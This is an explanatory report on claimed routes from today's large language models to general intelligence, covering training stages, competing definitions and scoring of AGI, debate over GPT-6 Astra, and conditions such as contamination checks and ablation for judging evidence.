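# Evidence for Proposed Routes from Existing Large Models to General Intelligence

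## What does a claimed route to general intelligence consist of?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work, though definitions differ, sometimes greatly. Large models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on text and often on images, sound or video. The main kind is the large language model (LLM), which underlies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many developers and researchers think engineers can get from these models to AGI through a series of changes, which this report calls a route. The proposed changes include adding computing power, training the models further in reasoning, giving them tools and memory, combining them with another kind of program, and having them do AI research themselves. Other researchers think these changes would fall short of AGI or lead to something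 else. Most routes change only one stage of building or running a model, so the dispute is hard to follow without knowing the stages.

### How developers make and run a large model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight or parameter. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose early layers come to detect edges while deeper layers detect faces. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism that determines which parts of the input matter most to the part being processed.

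Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, and zero when *p* is 1. The average of these errors over a large body of text is the model's prediction error, or loss, and pretraining consists of reducing it.

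The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. It may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training makes it usable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples and so learns the form of a good answer. Preference tuning then pushes it towards answers that people like better, using a separate model trained to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that separate model with a program, such as an exact-match check for a maths problem or a unit test for a coding task, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the algorithm favours those that beat the group's average.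 If every attempt fails, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Commercial developers disclose few details of how they train their models. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception. It documents an open model whose training includes a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. Its developers found that preference tuning improved the model's reasoning beyond what supervised examples alone had achieved, and prepared it for the reinforcement learning that followed. Sources disagree about how much the later stages add. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, credits pretraining with the broad base of ability and post-training with both shaping and extending it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, gives more weight to pretraining. It says that most of a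 model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) refines how the model reasons over that knowledge.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A model in use produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Anything it takes into account beyond its weights has to fit in its context window, the material it can process at once. A million tokens is a lot of prose, but Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, pointed out in an April 2026 interview, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, that it is only about 20 minutes of naively recorded live video.

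What a finished model can do also depends on inference compute, the computation it uses while answering, and on its harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated calls. Developers can increase inference compute by letting the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps or make many attempts. If a user asks for a market survey, the harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a request for a web search, and the harness runs the search, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. A model that pursues a goal in this way is called an agent. Its weights do not change as it works. An interviewer for the newsletter Big Technology raised a consequence of this with Hassabis in January 2026, saying that an AI can search the web but will not remember what it learns.

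According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more pretraining. The claim that "scaling" produced the last two years of progress is therefore unclear unless it specifies what was scaled.

### Five parts of a claim

A claim about a route needs a starting system, a proposed change, a mechanism by which the change is supposed to help, an endpoint, and a date or a cost. Slogans usually supply one or two of these. "Scaling will get us to AGI" gives a change, vaguely, and an endpoint, by name only. Here is one way to fill it in:

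> A developer starts from a leading transformer-based LLM of October 2026 and trains a successor of the same design with ten times the pretraining compute and enough extra data to match. To predict text better, the successor will have to capture more of what produces the text, including ways of reasoning that carry over to unfamiliar problems. It will do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of fields. The successor will exist by the end of 2029, and its training run will cost about $10 billion.

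The figures are only illustrative, and other people who like the slogan would fill it in differently, but a claim this specific can be disputed. If the developer also triples the amount of RLVR, success would not show that pretraining was responsible. If models with twice the compute of their predecessors do no better on unfamiliar problems, that would be evidence against the mechanism well before 2029. The mechanism is the part that slogans most often omit, and without it outsiders have to wait until the deadline to judge the claim.

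The endpoint in the example follows *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. A different endpoint can require a different route. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the pathway depends on whether a system must match or exceed people, and whether it must do so at all tasks, most or just some. They would also widen the starting system, and ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence. Forecast dates can also depend heavily on the endpoint. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are now old, but they still show that two endpoints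 that sound much the same can receive dates 69 years apart.

Forecast dates can also change independently of the rest of a claimed route. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. At Stanford in the spring, he predicted about 2030, give or take a year, in a transcript introduced by McDowell (2026). By October he expected it within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he says in Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, where the endpoint is a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with agents, but it uses the list Hassabis gave in April to describe what is still missing.

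### Continuing, extending, converting

Routes differ in what happens to the trained model. In some proposals, developers would make the next model much as they made the last one, but with more parameters, more data, or more compute for training or inference. Plans to greatly expand reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) belong in this group too, because RLVR is now an ordinary stage of training, although it would have looked like a new method a few years ago.

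Other proposals keep a trained model at the centre and add what it lacks, such as search tools, a store of notes that outlasts the conversation, or a way to update the weights after release. Hassabis calls the current version of this approach "duct tape". He complains that developers put everything into the context window, including unimportant or wrong information, and says that even with a vast, perfect memory, finding the item relevant to the current decision would still take resources.

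A third possibility is to make the model one component of a different system. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a net whose weave gets denser with more data and parameters but still has small holes. He wants to join the language model to a symbolic program, which manipulates explicit concepts by rules, because he thinks that people reach new ideas by revising a graph of concepts and that a network with fixed weights cannot revise its own. The language model would contribute to this system, but the decisive new ability would come from the symbolic program.

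The boundaries between these types of route are not sharp. A harness that generates thousands of candidate answers, tests them and builds on those that pass could be classed as an extended model or as a search program that uses a model. Asking where the new ability is supposed to come from usually settles the classification, which affects how much past evidence is worth. A trend measured on earlier models is direct evidence about a continuation, because the next model is another point on the same trend. For an extension, the trend is evidence about the model but not about the added part. For a conversion, it is very weak evidence, because the claim depends on a component that none of the measured systems had.

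Some well-funded projects aim for general intelligence without starting from an existing large model. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026, wants his new company to build a system that learns from its own experience without imitating human data at all. That system might reach AGI, but it would not be a route from existing large models.

### The trend can continue and still miss

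Arguments that extrapolate from charts to AGI rest on two claims. The continuation claim is that a measured trend, such as falling prediction error, will continue. The sufficiency claim is that if it does, the result will be AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat whether these claims are true as arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

The board game Go illustrates the difference. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If its successors had grown stronger every year since and would do so forever, the continuation claim would be true, but no version would ever invent a game as good as Go, because such a program can only output moves on a Go board. Hassabis draws a similar contrast between AlphaGo's famous Move 37, which was new, and inventing Go itself. He would like a system that comes up with Go when someone asks for a beautiful game that takes five minutes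 to learn and lifetimes to master. He thinks today's systems cannot do this, though he allows that a brilliant enough user might get them to do it.

With language models the gap is harder to see, since almost any task can take the form of text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 tokens in every 100 are routine and the other requires a kind of reasoning absent from the training data. A bigger model cuts the error on routine tokens from 2.00 to 1.60 but leaves the error on the rare ones at 6.00. The average error falls by nearly a fifth, from 2.04 to about 1.64. If general intelligence depends on that kind of reasoning, the bigger model is no closer to it. Real models may well improve on both sorts of token, but nobody can determine that from the average alone.

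Sarma and colleagues therefore expect to learn little from further benchmark gains, which both camps predict. They would instead check whether improvements from training runs of $10 billion or more extend to novel tasks, causal inference and long problems with many steps. They concede that designing tests to separate genuine generalisation from sophisticated interpolation is an unsolved problem, so nobody yet knows how to collect some of the evidence that would decide the matter.

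Present methods could also be sufficient indirectly. They might never produce AGI themselves but still produce a system good enough at research to invent methods that do. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism that rejects this indirect route as well. On this view, the missing breakthroughs require conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make, so people will have to make them first.

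### The main positions

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three archetypes. Their typology is useful for organizing these opinions but should not be treated as authoritative. They say that language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. The text also still describes Yann LeCun as working at Meta, which he left in 2025.

*Scaling maximalists* expect larger versions of current systems, together with AI-assisted research, to produce AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the named example. His claim comes close to having all five parts. He starts with models that are already good at coding and research, has them work on their successors, and assumes that each generation will be better at making the next. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted models at the level of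 Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. The label fits him a little awkwardly because in a pure scaling argument progress comes from extra compute, while in Amodei's loop much of it comes from the models' own research. Either mechanism could fail without the other failing.

*Paradigm-shift advocates* accept deep learning as a foundation but deny that scaling it will be enough. Some expect targeted innovations to lead to AGI in the 2030s or 2040s; others think AGI will require a more radical departure and arrive in the 2050s or later. LeCun, who now has his own start-up, AMI Labs, argues that systems built to predict the next token lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and discards the detail of individual words or pixels.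 He could accept that prediction error will keep falling for another decade without changing his argument, because he disputes whether that improvement is enough for general intelligence.

*Economic sceptics*, among them the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, may accept an early date for the capability itself, but they mainly doubt that it will transform the economy quickly. They point to the need for factories and robots, the slow pace of regulation and of reorganising firms, and political resistance. Sarma and colleagues put the transformation they predict in the 2040s or later. Whether an economic sceptic contradicts a route claim therefore depends on the claim's endpoint. The two may be compatible if the endpoint is a test score, but not if it is AI actually taking over most paid work.

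Hassabis's view doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. In the April interview, when he was still running Google DeepMind, he said that pretraining, learning from human feedback and step-by-step reasoning would almost certainly be part of the final design, and that he could not imagine them turning out to be a dead end. He said the remaining problems were continual learning (acquiring lasting new knowledge after training), long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. He put the odds at "about 50-50" between two possibilities: existing techniques might scale up to solve these problems with incremental innovation, or "one or two big ideas", but no more, might still be missing.

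Hassabis's even odds concern only whether present methods are enough to reach AGI, since both of the outcomes he describes end in AGI. The number is a judgement, not a calculation, and it seems to have shifted within months. In January he said, in the Big Technology interview as carried by CMSWire, that if pushed he would side with those who think big innovations are needed. His October date makes the question more pressing, because researchers would have only two to three years to find any missing idea and build it into a working system. It will also be hard to tell afterwards which outcome occurred, because Hassabis gave no rule for distinguishing a big idea from an incremental one. A training method that let models keep learning after release could plausibly count as either.

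## What counts as general intelligence, and has it been reached?

People define AGI in different ways. Some definitions concern paid work, while others concern performance compared with humans, a profile of mental abilities, or the speed of learning. A model can do well by one definition and badly by another, which is partly why informed people disagreed in September 2026 about whether AGI already existed.

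### Four kinds of definition

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must work largely unsupervised and outperform people, not just match them. The definition sets no requirement for how the system thinks. The Charter does not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Much valuable work is physical, so a system that can only operate a computer might not qualify under a literal reading, however capable it is.

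*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the yes-or-no question with a grid of performance and breadth. For performance, an Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a Competent one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman system beats everyone. Breadth separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess engine, for example, is Superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. Evaluators using the grid must decide which tasks to include and how many a system must pass to reach a level.

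*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychometric definition, based on the testing of human abilities. It requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at each. The standard is one such adult, not the pooled knowledge of all experts. The definition excludes physical skills such as movement and touch, and the paper does not present its measure as a predictor of automation. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, some of the co-authors concede that the definition may not be exactly what Dario Amodei or the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has in mind, so a low score would not by itself refute Amodei's forecasts.

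François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, proposed a fourth kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If one player takes ten minutes to learn an unfamiliar game and another takes ten thousand matches to reach the same standard, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

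*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence, starting from a model's expected performance across a range of tasks. The paper found that models' rankings on ARC-AGI differed from their rankings by users' votes, and did not carry over to practical tasks such as extracting names from text. Users' preferences don't measure general ability either, so the mismatch doesn't show which ranking is wrong. The proposal also requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over those choices.

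### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in quantifying a definition of general intelligence. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises over a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. They adapted ten of the broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10 points, so a total score of 100 means AGI.

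| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
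| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, procedures and events | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, avoiding false recall | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

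The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for inferring other people's beliefs, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the point for adapting. Memory retrieval has six points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and four for accuracy, meaning not making things up. Both models earned four points for fluency and none for accuracy, which the total of 4 out of 10 does not show.

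Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights but say that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, separates the theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the decisions made in applying it to AI. Those decisions are how to adapt the tests, what weights to use and where to set the pass mark, and whoever makes them ought to disclose them. Grading also takes judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but two graders may arrive at different totals.

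Adding the ability scores into a single total can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90, even though it would retain nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

### Which average?

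Their total is equivalent to an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, point for point. A geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, punishes imbalance, and a harmonic mean punishes it more. Three invented systems with scores on just two abilities show the difference:

| System | Ability A | Ability B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
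|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Uneven | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| One-sided | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence everywhere, since reasoning depends on working memory and learning on long-term memory. The proposed remedy uses all three means and everything between them. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

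> *M*ₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

An exponent *p* of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over every exponent from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic score of 58% for GPT-5, where Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57%.)

GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean and every stricter mean zero, so one ability would decide half of the combined score. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16%, but a replacement a thousand times smaller would halve that to 8%. These means also exaggerate small improvements. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. On the published scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from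 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 0% to about 54%.

Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. A system that scores 100 on every ability gets 100 from every mean, so the choice of mean matters less for deciding whether AGI has arrived than for estimating how far away it appears. The choice also affects any forecast that extends a line from GPT-4's score through GPT-5's.

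### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, answer yes. The four of them work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence, in different degrees and with different strengths.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases such as people show what is sufficient.
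3. It therefore does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mechanism or superhuman ability.
4. We infer intelligence in other people from what they do, and should judge machines the same way.
5. Leading language models do things that we would accept as evidence of general intelligence in a person.
6. So those models have general intelligence.

In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes the tiers of evidence for step 5. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that models meet the first two. They do not require the top tier, though it would remove all doubt, because hardly any human meets it.

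They also reply to ten common objections. According to ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, they answer the charge that models merely parrot their training data by pointing to new, unpublished maths problems that models have solved. They answer the claim that LLMs have no world model by arguing that having one just means being able to answer "what if" questions, and that a current LLM correctly predicts what happens to a glass and to a pillow dropped on a tiled floor. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would readily consider a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio.

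Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute steps 2 and 5 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues weaken the term until good results on known tasks are enough. They also argue that models produce only a statistical approximation of intelligence. Experiments can show whether models break down on unfamiliar tasks. But if statistical approximation can never count as intelligence, however well it performs, the second objection is purely philosophical and experiments are irrelevant to it.

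Salvaggio (2026) disputes step 4 in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He considers it circular to treat convincing language as proof of thought, because engineers build language models to produce convincing language. That seems right about chat, and it considerably weakens the lowest tier of evidence. It is a weaker objection to the maths results, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how persuasive it sounds.

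*Turing cycles* (2026), a short online essay, may be the most telling reply to Chen and colleagues for anyone assessing a route. It notes that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same. By their account a child has general intelligence, but nobody thinks that a child outperforms adults at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's Charter. The six steps of their argument could therefore all be sound even if no existing system meets that standard.

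### A general factor in model scores

Psychologists have used "general intelligence" in another sense since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, or *g*, is the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. It describes how the scores correlate, not how high they are.

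In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks in AI models for the general factor found in people's test scores, treating each model as a test-taker. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five core tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single factor accounts for 90% of the variation in these models' scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. Some of this is because newer models are better at nearly everything, and with the trend over time removed, the figure is 77%.

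The "fall" in the title comes from comparing periods. The general factor accounts for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories beginning to specialise in reasoning, coding and tool use, after all following the same recipe of bigger models and more data. For the period after that, the paper reports 64% on a group of four tests, but it had only four models to compare. Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor, and no second factor passes the paper's own significance test in any period where the test could be run.

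The correlations cannot establish Krakauer's conclusion that AI is heading towards a diverse collection of abilities and away from AGI. Average scores on the core tests rose from 59% to 80% between the same two periods. Models that surpassed people at everything could still have a weak general factor if their relative strengths differed, and uniformly mediocre models could have a strong one. The decline is tentative evidence, based on seven models per period, that a single number describes recent models less well than it described those of 2023, which is another reason to publish profiles alongside totals.

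### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a threshold.

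Brockman and Huang had both been more specific earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Brockman put progress at "70 to 80%" and expected an AGI that would still be uneven but could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Huang said AGI already existed, but he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero.

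Astra's results fall well short of showing that it meets the Charter's definition by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, even if physical jobs are excluded. According to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. People also fail tasks, and these scores don't measure how employees would have done on the same ones.

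Astra is at least Emerging on the grid in *Levels of AGI*. It appears to rate much higher in mathematics, where OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. A general rating of Competent seems plausible for work with text and software. To establish that rating, evaluators would have to compare Astra with skilled adults on a broad sample of tasks, because a few outstanding results in one field are not enough.

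The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published stop at GPT-5, so Astra's place on their scale can only be estimated. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra's most impressive advance, which was in that subject, would add nothing to the total. The score for memory storage would probably depend on the grader, and could range from zero with a strict one to most of the points with a lenient one. One test question requires the system to recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, which a model could do if its harness keeps notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can create an illusion of generality.

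Chollet's definition is the most favourable to the claim. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group. This is fairly direct evidence of efficient learning, but only within one family of small abstract environments. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Astra also easily meets the standard that Chen and colleagues propose, but its predecessors already met it in February, so by that standard the AGI era began well before September.

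Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, rejected Huang's announcement. AGI Society reports that he pointed to ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, with success on eight counting as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus also co-authored the Hendrycks definition, and both tests put more weight on breadth than on exceptional ability in any one field. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different objection from independent researchers and benchmark designers, who warn that Astra's record scores owe much to heavily optimised prompts. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 results somewhat supports this warning, though 62.7% on the standard harness is still high.

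AGI Society also discusses which system the claim refers to. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Once mathematicians have examined the proof, it might support Brockman's claim if he means that OpenAI as a company has reached AGI, but the claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra can do.

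## What evidence would show that a route works?

The argument over GPT-6 Astra was partly about definitions and partly about what its scores measured. The second problem affects every claimed route. A score should rise if a route is working, but it will also rise if the model was trained on similar questions, engineers improved the harness, or somebody spent more on each answer. Ten conditions help rule out these other explanations and stop people from changing a claim after seeing the results.

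| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Fixed endpoint | Which tasks, at what standard and with what resources, would count as AGI? |
| Prediction that could fail | Did anyone say beforehand what result would count against the route? |
| Construct validity | Does the test measure the ability it is supposed to measure? |
| Protection from contamination | Could the model have trained on the questions, or on close copies? |
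| Like-for-like conditions | Did the old and new systems have the same harness and budget? |
| Attribution | Does the gain disappear when researchers take out the proposed change? |
| Transfer | Does the gain appear on tasks that the developers did not have in mind? |
| Limited extrapolation | How far beyond the data does the forecast reach? |
| Disclosed cost | How much money, computation and human help did the result take? |
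| Independent repetition | Has anyone else obtained the same result? |

A claim that fails one of these conditions may still be true, but it has a known weakness that someone could check.

### Fixing the target in advance

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The system's generality is then its average performance:

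> *G* = E[Π(τ, *A*; *B*)]

Here *A* is the system, *B* is its budget, Π is its performance on a task τ, and E is the average over tasks drawn at their stated frequencies. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of routine office tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. It scores 87.5% if nine tasks in ten are routine, but 57.5% if only half are. A developer who chooses the mixture after seeing the results can largely choose the score. "Human-level" is also an imprecise target, as Majumdar points out, because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools.

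The prediction also has to come before the result. In the first section's invented example, a developer trains a successor with ten times the compute. The developer would need to publish the score the new model should reach on unfamiliar problems, and a lower score that would mean the mechanism had failed. Sceptics who say that large models cannot generalise should also name a result that would change their minds.

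ARC Prize made such a prediction about its ARC-AGI-3 games, and it failed. Before the launch, its staff expected that an AI able to solve the games might still need far more actions than a person. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. The result was informative because ARC Prize had stated its expectation and built a score that could contradict it.

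### Tests that measure something else

Language-model benchmarks often have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a maths problem written as a story also tests reading, and if the marking program accepts only one answer format, it also tests whether the model follows instructions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, found weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so some of the reported improvements may be due to chance.

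A benchmark can also simply contain errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model edits the code, and automatic tests decide whether the repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since the audit targeted hard ones. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so it is hard to tell whether a given score is too low or too high.

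Keeping the questions secret protects against memorised answers, but less well against practice on similar questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper introducing the games, describes how such practice could have happened with the organisation's two earlier puzzle tests. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Little in the private questions is then new to the model, even though nobody has leaked them. ARC Prize believes that leading models did benefit from this kind of exposure, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in a puzzle, although the prompt neither gave the colour code nor mentioned ARC. The trace shows that the model had learned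 the format, but not how much this raised its score.

### Finding the cause of a gain

Even a sound test can lead to the wrong conclusion about why a system did well. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network, attracted attention for its separate high-level and low-level modules. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examines whether this design explained the model's results. ARC Prize roughly reproduced the published results, including 32% on the private puzzles of its first test, then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time (ablation). The two-level design made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. A less publicised feature, an outer loop in which the network repeatedly refines its answer, contributed much more. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two ablation studies that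 also found the split into two modules was not the core factor. A route based on the two-level design would therefore have relied on a feature that contributed little to HRM's score.

A gain should also carry over to tasks that the designers had not studied. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three of its public games, then tried them on games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Duke harness helped the model, but much of that help was specific to certain games. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on every public game without any learning, by replaying moves recorded from human players.

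### ARC-AGI-3 as a worked example

ARC-AGI-3 is a good case for these conditions because ARC Prize has published its methods, prices and many replays, and because results on it changed so quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

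Twenty-five games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, whose developers agree not to keep the data, and holds back 55 more for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

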